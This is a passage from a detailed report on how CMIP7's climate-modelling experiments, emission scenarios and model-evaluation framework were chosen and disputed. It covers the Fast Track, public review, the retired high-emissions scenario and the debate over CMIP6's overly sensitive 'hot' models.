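CMIP told centres that the selection did not rank experiments scientifically "on any basis apart from timeline". In slides for a public meeting that April, CMIP (2024) added a second criterion, relevance to the intended user. But deciding which experiments the IPCC will need is a scientific judgement, and it affects which questions get answered first. The consultation paper justified several experiments on the grounds that the previous IPCC report had used similar ones. Others would help calibrate emulators, which are simple, fast models that imitate the complex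 ones. One centre objected that the kinds of experiments that had served the last report might not be the ones the next report needed.

For CMIP7, the Panel used no numbered criteria like those of CMIP6 and set no minimum number of centres. CMIP6 had its three scientific questions before the Panel endorsed any project, but the Panel was still working on CMIP7's scientific goals when it approved the Fast Track. Dunne and colleagues describe the resulting four questions as a synthesis based partly on the experiments that the community had proposed. The questions help explain the Fast Track list, but they can't have done much to determine it.

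The Panel also considered assigning experiments to particular models, which would have saved computing time. It decided against this because nobody can know how a new model will respond before running it, and related models are a poor guide. Dunne and colleagues cite two CMIP6 models with very similar atmospheric components, CESM2 and NorESM2-LM, whose climate sensitivities were 5.2 and 2.5 degrees.

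### Endorsement and registration compared

A community MIP can now register with CMIP as a whole project, and the Panel can also select one or two of its experiments for the Fast Track.

| | Endorsement in CMIP6 | Registration in CMIP7 | Fast Track in CMIP7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Panel and the WGCM's co-chairs | The project's leaders | The Panel, with the WGCM's approval |
| What the project gains | The CMIP6 name, full use of the archive, and a place in the common request for output | A public listing, access to standards and infrastructure, and possibly advice | Priority at many centres and a better chance of informing the IPCC report |
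| What a centre is asked to run | The core runs, plus all of Tier 1 for each project it joins | Whatever the project requests | The DECK, plus any Fast Track experiments it chooses |
| A novel experiment with little support | Needs a second group to try it and about eight centres | Can start with any centres its leaders can recruit | Has little chance unless it is mature before the deadline |

An unfamiliar idea is easier to get started under registration than it was under endorsement. In CMIP6, the ocean project FAFMIP had about six months to persuade enough modelling centres to take part. Today its leaders could start with three models, publish the results and use them to persuade other centres to join, though they would have no official label. WhatIfMIP, for example, can still run its experiments as a community MIP, even though the Panel thought they were too immature for the Fast Track.

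An experiment could still go from a new idea to the Fast Track quickly if it had the right backing. In an experiment called flat10, researchers simulate emissions of ten billion tonnes of carbon a year for a century and measure the resulting warming. Two follow-up experiments test what happens when emissions stop or turn negative. The design came from a paper led by Sanderson, and the task team drawing up the Fast Track also led the work on it. A trial used nine Earth system models, far more than the CMIP6 rule had required, and all three experiments are now in the Fast Track. They probably deserved their place, since the first round showed wide interest in them. But the task team was effectively recommending its own experiments, much as people with ties to applicants had helped judge proposals in CMIP6.

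### Less power, or a shorter list

The Panel has given up some control. It can't refuse a community MIP, and a centre no longer has to accept a project's entire Tier 1 to take part in one Fast Track experiment. The Fast Track seemed unlikely to displace community MIPs, since 22 of the 28 centres in the second survey said they would run their models for some of them afterwards.

But the Panel still influences what centres run first. In the first survey, all the centres interested in the Fast Track said they would prioritise it. In the open consultation, one project asked the Panel not to imply that only Fast Track simulations would matter to the IPCC, and another wanted the list kept small so that centres would have resources left for other work. Some respondents also asked whether the Panel or the MIPs owned the selected experiments.

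The Fast Track also affects what later projects can study. Many community MIPs need output from the core runs as a baseline, and a centre has to decide which variables to save while a simulation is running. In the first survey, 17 of the 25 centres said they would not repeat Fast Track experiments to supply variables that might be added in a longer list later. Centres may therefore not have saved the variables that a project starting in 2028 needs. However, most centres in the second survey promised to save extra output where they could, using CMIP6's list as a guide.

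The Panel gave up its power to keep projects out, which it had seldom used in CMIP6. Its power to say which experiments should come first is probably stronger than before, because the list is now short enough that centres can realistically run most of it, and the IPCC's deadline gives them a reason to. This power is still limited, since every Fast Track experiment is optional and centres had two chances to object before the Panel decided.

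The change has weakened coordination among the projects. In CMIP6, the Panel could make an applicant remove a duplicate experiment before endorsing the project. It now encourages registered projects to compare plans, but has little power over those that do not. Participants at Hamburg saw a need for more collaboration between MIPs and suggested an online workshop. One centre told the Project Office that it was unsure how the growing number of community MIPs would develop, or how well they would fit with the Fast Track.

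Projects may also use their new freedom over timing less than the Panel hoped. Eight of the nine that responded to the open consultation as organisations planned to follow the Fast Track's timetable, and the other thought it was too small. These nine may not be typical, because a project with no interest in the IPCC's schedule had less reason to respond. Still, the answers suggest that the wish to be in the IPCC report caused much of the crowding in CMIP6, and ending endorsement does not remove that wish.

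### The timetable in practice

The Fast Track has run late, partly for reasons that centres foresaw. In the second survey, some warned that they could not finish their simulations by mid-year if the inputs for future scenarios arrived only in early 2026. The organisers were also worried, and agreed at Hamburg that the Panel and ScenarioMIP's committee would prepare a "Plan B".

The archive was another bottleneck. In February 2026, CORDEX (2026), WCRP's programme for regional climate modelling, was still waiting for the next version of the Earth System Grid Federation's system, which it expected within weeks. Reviewers also had to check the model descriptions that centres must supply before publishing, and CMIP appealed for more volunteers to do this, estimating that it would take each of them about half an hour a week.

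Some CMIP7 data had reached researchers by mid-November 2026, but it is unclear which centres had published by then or how much of the Fast Track they had finished. Centres were originally meant to deliver their data by the end of 2026, leaving about ten weeks for analysis before the IPCC's March deadline. A centre that misses the deadline can still publish its Fast Track runs, and one project had asked the Panel to encourage this because many of the experiments would still be scientifically useful.

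## How disagreements are settled without a tribunal

CMIP has no tribunal for scientific disputes and apparently no written procedure for them. The WIP's 2024 rules provide arbitration only for appointments, and its fallback, a vote, doesn't help anyone who isn't entitled to vote. A modelling centre, a MIP's committee or an outside scientist who thinks the Panel chose the wrong experiment seems to have no right to a hearing. The JSC can refuse to approve a recommendation, but this veto is not a procedure for hearing both sides. The Panel's terms of reference may contain a clause on disputes, though nobody seems to have invoked one in the recent cases.

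In practice, scientists use several informal means.

- Open comment. The Panel or a MIP publishes a draft and invites centres, users and referees to respond. Dingley and colleagues call the design of CMIP7 the most open of any phase so far.
- Separation. A contested item moves to a project of its own, as future scenarios did in 2014. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, which sets out CMIP7's emission scenarios, leave deliberate cooling of the planet to GeoMIP and new methods of removing carbon dioxide to CDRMIP.
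- Deferral. Several reviewers of the scenarios wanted detailed economic projections to run past 2100. The scenario team agreed in principle, but had no time to assemble the population and income data, and left the idea to a later phase.
- Delegation. A task team works out a proposal before the Panel has to take a position.
- Escalation. The Panel takes the problem to its parent body or to the JSC.

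Separation and deferral are attractive because nobody has to admit to being wrong. They are less useful when everyone has to accept the same choice, such as a deadline or a set of emissions.

### The design paper under public review

The best record of open disagreement about CMIP7 is the public review of its design paper. The journal *Geoscientific Model Development* posts the draft, the comments and the replies, so anyone can see who asked for what. Two referees and three sets of readers commented between 22 January and 1 March 2025, and Dunne and colleagues replied to all of them on 12 April.

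| Objection | Raised by | What the authors did |
|---|---|---|
| The draft implied that CMIP6's most heat-sensitive models were wrong | Anonymous referee | Removed the passage |
| A limit on errors in historical carbon dioxide was arbitrary | Chris Jones, the other referee | Replaced it with general guidance |
| The "guiding research questions" had not guided the design | Chris Jones | Renamed the questions |
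| Control runs needed stability limits for all major parts of the climate | Chris Jones | Added a few global measures and declined the rest |
| Runs with an abrupt change in carbon dioxide were too short at 150 years | Six members of CFMIP, the cloud project | Asked for 300 years |
| The draft overlooked national climate assessments | Cath Senior | Renamed the "AR7 Fast Track" the "Assessment Fast Track" |
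| Much of the section on the Project Office was unnecessary | Anonymous referee | Shortened it but kept it |

The dispute over historical carbon dioxide had the most at stake. The draft suggested that models which calculate the concentration from emissions should match the historical record to within 5 parts per million. Jones, a referee, pointed out that many models might miss that target and asked whether the Panel would exclude them. He wrote that acceptance criteria would be a big change for CMIP and needed much more consultation. The authors agreed, confirmed that no model would be excluded, and now ask centres only to try to improve on CMIP6.

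Jones also recalled that the experiments had come first, and asked whether the authors had fitted the research questions to them afterwards. They replied that the Panel had developed the questions in parallel with the experiments, and they relabelled the questions "fundamental research questions". The new label made the paper more accurate but did not change the experiments.

CFMIP's scientists argued for longer runs, citing a study of ten models which found that it takes about 400 simulated years to estimate the eventual warming to within 5%. The revised paper adopted 300 years. CFMIP had already asked for that length during the consultation on the Fast Track, so the review partly corrected an inconsistency between two documents. CFMIP also complained about credit. The draft named two other MIPs as likely to advance research on ocean temperature patterns but left out CFMIP, whose experiments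 had done much to establish the subject. The revision gave clouds more space but no longer discussed what individual MIPs would contribute.

None of these comments could easily have changed which experiments CMIP7 included. Jones wrote that the main decisions were already made and that it was too late for substantial changes, so he concentrated on how the paper explained those decisions. The Panel had approved the Fast Track ten months before the first referee's report.

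Largely the same people also made the decisions and answered the objections. Dunne and colleagues list the Panel's eight voting members in March 2025, and all eight co-wrote the paper. The journal's editor could reject an inadequate reply and delay publication, but could not add or remove an experiment. Public review works well for finding unclear instructions and exaggerated claims. Someone who opposed the whole design had a better chance of changing it in the two surveys before Hamburg, when the list of experiments was still open.

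### The high-emissions scenario

The highest scenario was RCP8.5 in CMIP5 and SSP5-8.5 in CMIP6. The 8.5 in both names is the radiative forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre. That is somewhat more than the 7.4 produced by quadrupling carbon dioxide in the invented model described earlier. Researchers used these scenarios to study severe climate change, and banks and insurers used them as stress tests. Critics argued that the world was very unlikely to emit as much as the scenarios assumed. Van Vuuren and colleagues cite published criticism from 2017, 2020 and 2024.

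There were also good reasons to keep a high scenario. Researchers who study the effects of climate change wanted one as high as was plausible, so they could examine the worst risks. The critics objected mainly to emissions they considered implausible, so a lower top scenario could in principle satisfy both groups, but it was difficult to decide how much lower it should be.

ScenarioMIP's steering committee ran the process, which took almost three years from the first workshop to the final paper.

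| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | Workshop in Reading, UK |
| September 2023 | Two public webinars on the first ideas |
| Late 2023 | Review by an advisory group of about 80 people |
| May 2024 | Open review by scientists and users |
| September 2024 | Modelling teams start to calculate emissions |
| 30 January 2025 | Public review of the draft paper begins |
| 19 February 2025 | CMIP announces WCRP's endorsement |
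| 25 January 2026 | The authors post full replies to the comments |
| 7 April 2026 | The final paper appears |

The modelling teams use integrated assessment models, which calculate emissions from assumptions about the economy, energy and land use. According to ScenarioMIP (2026), seven teams took part, and several models produced versions of each scenario. One version of each scenario became the "marker" that climate models use. A working group of the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC) organised the selection, and the scenario team discussed the results with representatives of the CMIP Panel and with potential users.

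No single body therefore made the final decision. WCRP lists a joint statement, endorsed by the JSC, on both the process and the proposed scenarios. CMIP (2026) dates the news of that endorsement to 19 February 2025. The journal posted the first referee's report a day later, so the JSC had approved the proposal without waiting for formal peer review.

The committee was also judging its own earlier work. *ScenarioMIP workshop* (van Vuuren, Tebaldi and O'Neill, 2023) lists all three as the committee's co-chairs, and van Vuuren and Tebaldi had also led ScenarioMIP in CMIP6. They still abandoned SSP5-8.5, whose emissions van Vuuren and colleagues now call implausible because renewable energy has become cheaper, countries have adopted climate policies, and recent emissions have followed a lower path.

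The new top scenario, called High, assumes that governments roll back current climate policies and renewable energy expands much more slowly. Its emissions in 2100 are about a third above today's. bne IntelliNews' *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time* (2026), citing the news site Carbon Brief, reports that the highest scenario now leads to 3.3°C of warming by 2100, down from 4.6°C. The climate could respond more strongly than this estimate assumes, and IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7* warns that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100.

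#### What the reviewers changed

Jean-François Lamarque, who had chaired the CMIP Panel until 2022, was one of the referees. He thought the draft's High scenario still looked close to RCP8.5, and asked whether the criticisms were unfounded or whether the authors had ignored them. The authors replied that preliminary estimates put the scenario's forcing below 7 watts per square metre. They conceded that they had not dealt with another major criticism, that the scenarios leave out the damage climate change would do to the economy.

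In the final paper, Van Vuuren and colleagues defend leaving climate damage out of the scenarios. Other researchers will combine the scenarios with climate projections to estimate that damage, so including it from the start would count it twice. Integrated assessment models also represent many kinds of damage poorly. These are sound practical reasons, but the omission matters most in the High scenario, where the damage would be greatest. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge this and call plausibility "a subjective judgment".

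Another reader, Massimo Tavoni, pointed to the political backlash against climate policy and asked for a scenario in which emissions stay high until after the middle of the century and then fall very quickly. The authors added it as "High-to-Low", bringing the number of scenarios from six to seven. Public review therefore had more effect here than on the CMIP7 design paper, even though the JSC had already endorsed the proposal.

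Other commenters got less.

- David Huard, who works for a provider of climate services, wanted estimates of how likely each scenario was, because people planning for floods or heat need them. The authors declined, since such estimates require judgements on which researchers do not agree. They encouraged others to do the work.
- Nathan Gillett wanted the medium scenario to have high priority after 2100, since recent studies suggested that emissions near that level were the most likely. The authors kept the priority on the two extremes, which researchers on climate impacts preferred.
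- Tejal Kanitkar, Akhil Mythri and T. Jayaraman objected that a fixed map of future land use carries assumptions about incomes, food and trade, and so about which countries must cut emissions. They asked for several land-use versions of each emissions path. The authors replied that comparisons of several models had found no robust effect on climate, and left such variants to other projects.
- Fiona O'Connor and four co-signers thought that every scenario assumed rapid improvement in air quality. After further discussion with most of them, the authors kept the assumption and offered to produce variants if the aerosol project, AerChemMIP, wanted them.

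The objection about land use best shows the limits of separation. The paper may be right that global temperature is not sensitive to the choice, but Kanitkar and co-signers were also worried about which futures later studies would treat as normal. A separate project that few centres run would do little about that.

On the journal's discussion page for *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, the team posted brief acknowledgements in March 2025 and detailed answers only ten months later, when the emissions calculations were nearly complete. The team also disclosed there that some authors sat on the journal's editorial board and that most expected to use the scenarios in their own research.

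Critics also had to wait before they could analyse the full data publicly. Pielke, who writes the newsletter *The Honest Broker*, quotes terms that restricted the scenario data to work towards peer-reviewed publications and banned posting analyses on social media or in the press. He used the smaller dataset published with the paper instead. The full emissions data became public on 1 September 2026, almost five months after the paper.

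Nine years passed between the 2017 criticism and the replacement scenario. Much of the delay came from CMIP's phases. The CMIP6 scenarios were already in place, and centres could not redo years of simulations each time someone published an objection. Each year of lower emissions also weakened the case for SSP5-8.5, which made the decision easier. The committee might have found it much harder if the evidence had stayed as it was in 2017.

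The new scenarios did not end the confusion over who is responsible for them. According to the Pacific news outlet PINA, the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, has stressed that there are no "IPCC scenarios", only published ones that the IPCC assesses. The IPCC therefore did not choose the scenarios that critics may blame it for.

### Research project or regular service

CMIP's scientists also disagree about what the project is for. CMIP now tries to be both a research project, which can change its models and questions whenever someone has a better idea, and a service, which has to deliver a familiar product on time to users who dislike surprises. Dunne and colleagues list four roles for it: testing models, scientific inquiry, exploring plausible futures, and supporting policy assessments.

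They also acknowledge the critics. Papers by Gavin Schmidt and co-authors and by Christian Jakob and co-authors in 2023, and by Bjorn Stevens in 2024, argued that a more sustained effort might serve assessments and other users better than CMIP does. One argument is that modelling centres bear most of the cost of CMIP, while much of the scientific credit goes to people who analyse the results. If another organisation produced the routine projections, the centres might have more time for research.

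Dunne and colleagues answer that nobody could run such a service yet, because no single centre, national body or international body has the necessary models and infrastructure. They add that organisations outside research might take over parts of the CMIP7 design in a later phase. This is an argument about timing and does not refute the critics' main point.

Participants discussed "operationalisation" in several sessions at Hamburg in March 2024, but CMIP (2024) reports that they meant different things by it. That is an obstacle, since one person may want annual updates to the forcing data while another wants a permanent forecasting centre with its own staff. The Panel recommended a scoping report by early 2025 on whether regular delivery was viable, and the WGCM endorsed the recommendation. O'Rourke says a group drawn from CMIP, the WGCM, the WIP and elsewhere worked on it through 2024 and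 2025.

The result was a 2025 proposal led by Helene Hewitt, *Towards provision of regularly updated climate data from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project*. It keeps CMIP involved and makes delivery more regular in stages. In April 2026 Dunne listed the next steps as a trial of annual forcing updates, a new panel to oversee forcings, and a plan for climate projections every five years, timed to match the global stocktake, which reviews progress under the Paris Agreement.

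CMIP7 partly separates the two purposes by splitting the Fast Track from the community MIPs. The anonymous referee of the design paper welcomed the split as a first attempt at a needed change, and blamed much of the strain on short-term funding with no international coordination. Cath Senior asked for the paper to explain more clearly that the idea had come partly from overloaded modelling groups. But the same centres still run both kinds of experiment, so the split does not give them more staff or computing time.

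The disagreement extends to WCRP and its sponsors. At the JSC's meeting in April 2026, a WMO director said the organisation was tying research more closely to delivering services. WCRP's account of a separate discussion includes a warning against moving too far from fundamental science. WCRP's budget cuts also make it harder to start a service.

Three years after the papers by Schmidt, Jakob and their co-authors, the critics have changed the agenda but have not obtained a separate service. Stevens, at least, was still dissatisfied in 2025, as his comment on CMIP's history showed. The annual forcings give supporters of a service a first practical step, which both sides can accept because researchers need current data too. Nobody has yet had to make the harder choice of whether research centres or another body should produce the routine projections.

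### The complaint about slow journals

By spring 2026, researchers worried that journals would not review their papers on CMIP7 data in time for the IPCC. CMIP says in its guidance that the Panel knew of the concern about papers analysing the Fast Track and had raised it with the JSC. The Panel had no journal arrangement of its own to offer these researchers, because CMIP7's special issues are limited to papers on experiment designs, model descriptions, infrastructure and forcing data.

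The timetable explains the worry. In a May update, CMIP told centres that the archive should be able to publish CMIP7 data from 1 June 2026. That left researchers nine and a half months to download the data, analyse them, write a paper and get it through review before the IPCC's deadline of 15 March 2027. The CMIP7 design paper took more than eight months to get from its first referee's report to publication. A paper that took as long would have had to be in review by early July, about five weeks after the archive opened.

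Such delays can also come from the authors. The scenario paper took 14 months from posting to publication, and its authors spent most of that time writing replies and keeping the text consistent with the emissions calculations. The final version appeared within about ten weeks of the full replies being posted. Both examples are long design papers with many authors, so they are only a rough guide to how quickly an ordinary analysis would be published.

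The JSC took up the complaint at its meeting on 27–29 April 2026 and agreed to work with CMIP's leaders on a statement to the wider community recognising the need for faster review. WCRP's action list mentions only a "potential statement" whose form the leaders still had to discuss. The action is due before the committee's next meeting, in the last quarter of the year. No statement seems to have followed so far.

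The problem quickly reached the JSC, but the committee had little power over it. The JSC cannot give orders to journal editors or to the unpaid scientists who review papers. It could ask editors to find referees early or ask scientists to accept more review requests, and either might help a little. Making reviews much shorter would add risk, since an error that a hurried referee missed could end up in the IPCC's report.

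The JSC does not control the deadline either, because governments decide the IPCC's timetable. In October 2025 they were still divided over it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reports that many wanted the main reports ready for the 2028 global stocktake, while others wanted more time for government review. They did not agree on a compromise with a longer schedule. More time would have helped climate researchers too, but governments were arguing mainly about their own needs.

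Authors whose papers are still in review therefore have the most reason to be dissatisfied. The public record contains little of the journals' side of the dispute, and a statement drafted only by WCRP and CMIP would not add it.

### Abstention and its limits

A tribunal would have little to enforce, because no CMIP committee can order a publicly funded centre to run anything. A centre that rejects the High scenario can skip it and explain why. If enough centres did so, the scenario would fail even if the JSC had endorsed it. The organisers therefore have good reason to consult centres early and avoid decisions that only a narrow majority supports.

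Refusing to take part gives leverage only to people who have something to withhold. A modelling centre can refuse to use its computing time, but Kanitkar and co-signers could not make anyone run their land-use variants. Huard's clients can ignore the new scenarios, but then they lose the most recent projections. Commenters without a model have to rely on persuasion, and the public record shows that it sometimes works. Tavoni got a new scenario by making a specific proposal that fitted what the organisers already wanted to study.

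That settlement also meant more work for the centres. Van Vuuren and colleagues ask them to run each scenario from 2025 to 2150 and encourage at least five runs of each. For a centre that does both, High-to-Low could add 630 simulated years, more than half the length of the entire DECK. The organisers can end many arguments by adding an experiment, which is partly how CMIP6 grew, but centres then have to fund the experiment or decline to run it.

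Disputes can also last a long time. FIO has been waiting since 2014 for its ocean experiment to get a place in the DECK, longer than the argument over the high scenarios lasted. Such delays are tolerable when each side can carry on with its own research, but they cause more harm when thousands of studies depend on the disputed choice. Regular five-year projections would at least give critics a known date for the next decision, whereas the gap between CMIP's phases has varied.

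## Who decides how the models are judged

The CMIP Panel decides which experiments a model must run, but leaves others to judge how good the model is. Researchers and assessment bodies such as the IPCC make that judgement when they choose which results to use. This division of labour became difficult in CMIP6, when many models warmed more than other evidence supported.

### Conditions of entry

The Panel sets conditions on what a centre runs and how it delivers the output. It mostly gives advice on the quality of a simulation, even where it could set a standard. For example, Dunne and colleagues set no requirement for how stable a model must be when its control run starts. They describe what earlier models achieved and suggest that surface temperature should ideally drift by much less than the historical warming rate of 1 degree per century. The protocol would still accept a model that drifted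 faster, although it would be hard to use.

The Panel appears never to have ranked the models or excluded one because of its results. The nearest it came was probably the draft limit on errors in historical carbon dioxide, which was withdrawn from the CMIP7 design after Chris Jones objected. Private advice to a centre would leave no public record, but a formal exclusion would be hard to hide, because the archive is open and CMIP publishes which models were due to take part. CMIP6 is the best test of the Panel's restraint, since the models that warmed too much stayed in the archive and kept the CMIP6 name.

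### The models that ran hot

A model's climate sensitivity is the eventual warming it produces from a doubling of carbon dioxide. CLEX (2021), an Australian research centre, explains that this value results from how the model represents clouds, ice and other processes. The modelling centre does not set it. Schmidt and Hausfather report in *Hot models and assessed warming* that models' sensitivities had long ranged from about 2 to 4.7 degrees. In 2020, Gerald Meehl and co-authors reported a range of 1.8 to 5.6 degrees for the CMIP6 models.

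Other evidence pointed to a narrower range. In 2021 the IPCC judged that the true value was "likely" between 2.5 and 4 degrees, meaning a chance of about two in three. In a May 2022 comment in *Nature*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and four co-authors criticised how the CMIP6 models were commonly used. The figures below come from their companion article in Carbon Brief, *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022).

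| Test | Share of CMIP6 models |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity above 5 degrees | 18% |
| Sensitivity outside the IPCC's "very likely" range (a 90% chance) | about 20% |
| Sensitivity above that of every CMIP5 model | 27% |
| Transient response outside the IPCC's likely range of 1.4 to 2.2 degrees | 40% |
| Sensitivity outside the IPCC's likely range of 2.5 to 4 degrees | 60% |

A model outside the likely range could still be right, because the IPCC left about a one-in-three chance that the true value lies outside that range. But if the models had matched the IPCC's probabilities, about a third would have fallen outside the likely range and a tenth outside the very likely range, and the actual shares were roughly double those.

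Bloomberg's *Why Are Some Climate Models Running Red Hot?* traces the extra warming to more sophisticated treatments of ice, water and clouds, so better physics may have caused part of the problem. Many of the most sensitive models reproduced historical temperatures poorly, and those that researchers tested on the last ice age did poorly on that too. In E&E News' *Climate models got hotter. Why they might be overshooting*, a researcher, Zhu, whose team had tested one such model against observed records, said the model would probably project too much warming.

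Yet the CMIP6 models as a group were better than their predecessors in other ways. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, points to smaller errors in the Southern Ocean, sea ice and rainfall. If a committee had thrown out models for their sensitivity alone, some of these improvements could have been lost.

### What the IPCC's authors did

Earlier IPCC reports had mostly averaged the models and used their spread as a measure of uncertainty. The 2021 report instead presented what it called assessed warming. It averaged the results of three studies that had weighted the CMIP6 models by how well each matched the observed temperature record. It then combined that average with projections from an emulator tuned for the report to match the best estimate of climate sensitivity.

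The change lowered assessed warming in 2100 by 0.2 to 0.7 degrees relative to the plain average of the models, depending on the emissions scenario. That is 15% to 29% less warming between 2015–2020 and 2100.

But the method produced only global figures for temperature and sea level. Someone studying rainfall in Kenya or heatwaves in Spain still had to use the individual models, including the hot ones. For such studies, the IPCC also organised results by the amount of warming instead of by date. If one model reaches 2 degrees of warming in 2040 and another in 2055, a researcher compares rainfall around 2040 in the first with rainfall around 2055 in the second. How fast the hot model warms then no longer matters, and its simulation of rainfall remains useful.

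An engineer cannot use this approach to find out when warming will reach 2 degrees. Some effects also depend on how fast the world warms or where aerosols are at the time, so two models at the same temperature are not always comparable.

### One model, one vote

The argument over equal treatment is much older than CMIP6. *The end of model democracy?* (Knutti, 2010) traces the phrase in its title to Vladimir Kattsov, who used it at an IPCC meeting in 2006. Anyone could contribute a model to CMIP3, so the collection was neither a random sample nor a systematic one. The models also shared code, data and expertise. Research at the time suggested that about 25 of them behaved like only five to ten independent models.

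In an invented example, five models project warming of 2.5, 2.8, 3.0, 4.6 and 4.7 degrees, and the last two are versions of one centre's model.

- With one vote per model, the average is 3.5 degrees.
- With one vote per centre, it is 3.2.
- Without the hot centre, it is 2.8.

All three are simple averages of the same results, so the choice of who gets a vote accounts for the whole difference.

Knutti did not conclude that experts should simply pick the best models. Forecasters can check a weather forecast the next day, but nobody can check a projection for 2100 in time to use the result. Researchers therefore have to test models on the present and past climate, and a good score on those tests often has little bearing on the projection. A model that simulates the Indian monsoon well may be poor at predicting Arctic sea ice. Model builders also tune their models to some of the same observations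 evaluators use, so a good match may prove little.

Knutti also warned that rewarding agreement would push models towards one another and make scientists overconfident. They can learn more from an extreme model that fails than from another one in the middle of the range. He thought it would be less controversial to drop a few very poor models, such as any that violated the conservation of mass, than to agree on the best one. The hot models were a harder case, because they broke no law of physics and their sensitivity was unlikely but possible.

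In 2017 Knutti and co-authors proposed a scheme that gave less weight to models that simulated the present poorly and to near-duplicates of other models. They tested it by treating each model in turn as the real world and checking how well the others, once weighted, predicted it. Collins (2017), in *Still weighting to break the model democracy*, accepted that weighting all models equally was flawed and called the scheme a step forward but not the final answer. The scheme had worked for Arctic sea ice, where known errors in the models are closely tied to the projection. For rainfall, models can disagree even on whether a region will become wetter or drier, and researchers have found no simple measurement for deciding which models should get more weight.

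Hausfather and co-authors offered a simpler remedy in 2022. Researchers who need projections for specific dates can leave out every model whose transient response falls outside 1.4 to 2.2 degrees. The remaining models closely reproduce the IPCC's assessed warming. Researchers can still use the hot models to study unlikely but severe outcomes, since there is still a more than 5% chance that the true sensitivity exceeds 5 degrees.

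The screen has a serious drawback, because it discards 40% of the models along with everything those models get right. Hausfather and co-authors acknowledge this in Carbon Brief, citing drought in the south-west of North America, where projections vary widely for reasons that have little to do with sensitivity. They therefore prefer to organise results by warming level where the date is not essential. Richard Betts of the Met Office, who was not a co-author, told Bloomberg that the hot models could still help to give the fullest picture of potential impacts if used in this way.

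### Where the dispute went

People who depend on CMIP still had questions about the hot models after the comment in *Nature*. ISIMIP, a project that compares models of climate impacts such as floods and crop losses, had selected five CMIP6 models as inputs, and two of them were hot. *Too Hot To Be True?* (2022), ISIMIP's slides for a workshop that year, asked whether these models were really too hot and what the project should do about them. The slides list five experts for the discussion, all from institutes that build climate models, including Olivier Boucher, who joined the CMIP Panel the following year. People close to CMIP were therefore willing to discuss the problem, but as individual scientists rather than on CMIP's behalf.

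Europe's regional modellers feed the output of global models into more detailed regional ones. After critics complained that the choice of global models was not rigorous, the modellers built their own framework to assess which ones are suitable. *GCM Selection and Ensemble Design* describes it.

Large projects have the resources for that work, but a small team studying fisheries or malaria may not know about the problem. Climate Foresight's *The "hot model" problem* cites a study that projected a mass extinction of ocean species after 18 degrees of warming by 2300, an outcome the article calls extremely unlikely. Bloomberg reports that the *Nature* comment raised the concern that encouraging good practice was nobody's job.

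### The Rapid Evaluation Framework

CMIP has since built a system that measures every model in the same way. Before that, each centre usually evaluated its own model with its own methods. *Rapid Evaluation Framework for the CMIP7 Assessment Fast Track* (Hoffman, Hassler and colleagues, 2026) explains that the results were scattered across papers and often came out too late for an assessment. The Panel set up a task team on benchmarking and approved its design for the framework in July 2024. A version for CMIP6 data opened in October 2025, and one for CMIP7 followed in March 2026.

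The framework works in four steps.

1. A centre publishes its output in the shared archive, and software checks the format and labels. By agreement with the Panel, the framework does not evaluate output that fails to meet the standards.
2. The framework works out which comparisons the available data allow.
3. Four existing packages of evaluation software run those comparisons.
4. The numbers, maps and charts appear on a public dashboard.

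Centres can also run the software privately while they are still developing a model.

The first version has 25 groups of diagnostics, which compare a model with observations or with other models on subjects such as sea ice, soil carbon and El Niño. The task team chose them with the help of a survey that drew 53 responses, but practical limits also affected the choice. The team dropped ocean heat content because none of the packages had code to calculate it, although the IPCC had used observations of ocean heat to judge which models were too sensitive.

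The observations have weaknesses too. Six of the 28 reference datasets end more than five years before the CMIP7 historical run does, and most diagnostics do not yet account for measurement uncertainty. A model may therefore appear wrong partly because of flaws in the observations.

The framework also calculates each model's climate sensitivity, but has no reference value to compare it with because nobody can observe sensitivity directly. The dashboard will therefore show a hot model's high sensitivity without indicating that it is too high. The model's historical warming is easier to check because the framework compares it with the observed record.

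#### Scores and the temptation to tune

Some diagnostics produce scores between 0 and 1. Hoffman and colleagues write that these scores are not meant to separate good models from bad ones. In their example, an Australian model gets the seasonal timing of global plant growth about right but makes the seasonal swing too small. In the tropics, it simulates too much growth and the timing is worse. A global score would not show these tropical errors, which matter to someone studying the Amazon.

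A referee of the paper also warned that once centres know which measures users look at, they will concentrate on those and neglect other processes. Models might converge on the observed warming trend and a mid-range transient response, and the narrower spread would look like progress even if nobody understood the climate any better. Knutti had given much the same warning in 2010.

Hoffman and colleagues replied that centres already had these tools and data, so the framework did not create the risk. They added that the diagnostics were too numerous, and the observations too inconsistent with one another, for a model to score well on all of them by tuning. This is a good answer to the fear that centres will tune for everything at once, but it is less convincing for a few prominent results, such as historical warming, which many users will check first. A centre whose last model simulated too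 much warming has an obvious reason to tune the next one to match the observed warming.

### The panel that will govern it

Whoever chooses the diagnostics affects which models look good. That task is passing from CMIP's task team to a new panel under ESMO. ESMO's Steering Group invited applications to join it on 1 July 2026, with a deadline of 14 August. CMIP's *Open call for Climate-Rapid Evaluation Framework Panel members* (2026) sets out the plan.

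| Feature | Plan |
|---|---|
| Open seats | Two co-chairs and up to 13 members, all unpaid |
| Ex-officio seats | The CMIP Panel, the WIP, CORDEX, ESMO's working group on observations, the Digital Earths project, and the projects that manage reference observations (obs4MIPs) and forcing data (input4MIPs) |
| Temporary seats | The co-leads of the task team that developed the framework, until the handover is complete |
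| Term | At least two years, with most members expected to serve four |
| Final approval of members | ESMO's Steering Group |

Other groups can request an ex-officio seat if they justify it. The panel will write the criteria for including diagnostics, reference datasets and software, set up a process for endorsing them, and control changes to those already in use. O'Rourke describes its power as approving new diagnostics, datasets and packages for the public version. According to the same slides, ESMO's panel will defer to the CMIP Panel on anything related to CMIP, so the committee that sets the experiments will keep a say in how CMIP measures the results.

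Under the conflict-of-interest rules, anyone who works on delivering the framework should stay off the panel, though they can apply to co-chair a technical operations team. People with a vote on another ESMO panel cannot apply either. The call does not bar employees of modelling centres, so members may help choose the measures the public uses to judge their own employer's model.

ESMO planned to hold the first meeting in September 2026, but it is unclear whether ESMO has appointed the panel. Hoffman and colleagues wrote in August that the panel was still being formed, and CMIP's web page on the framework still listed it as a plan in late September.

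### How CMIP wants people to use the results

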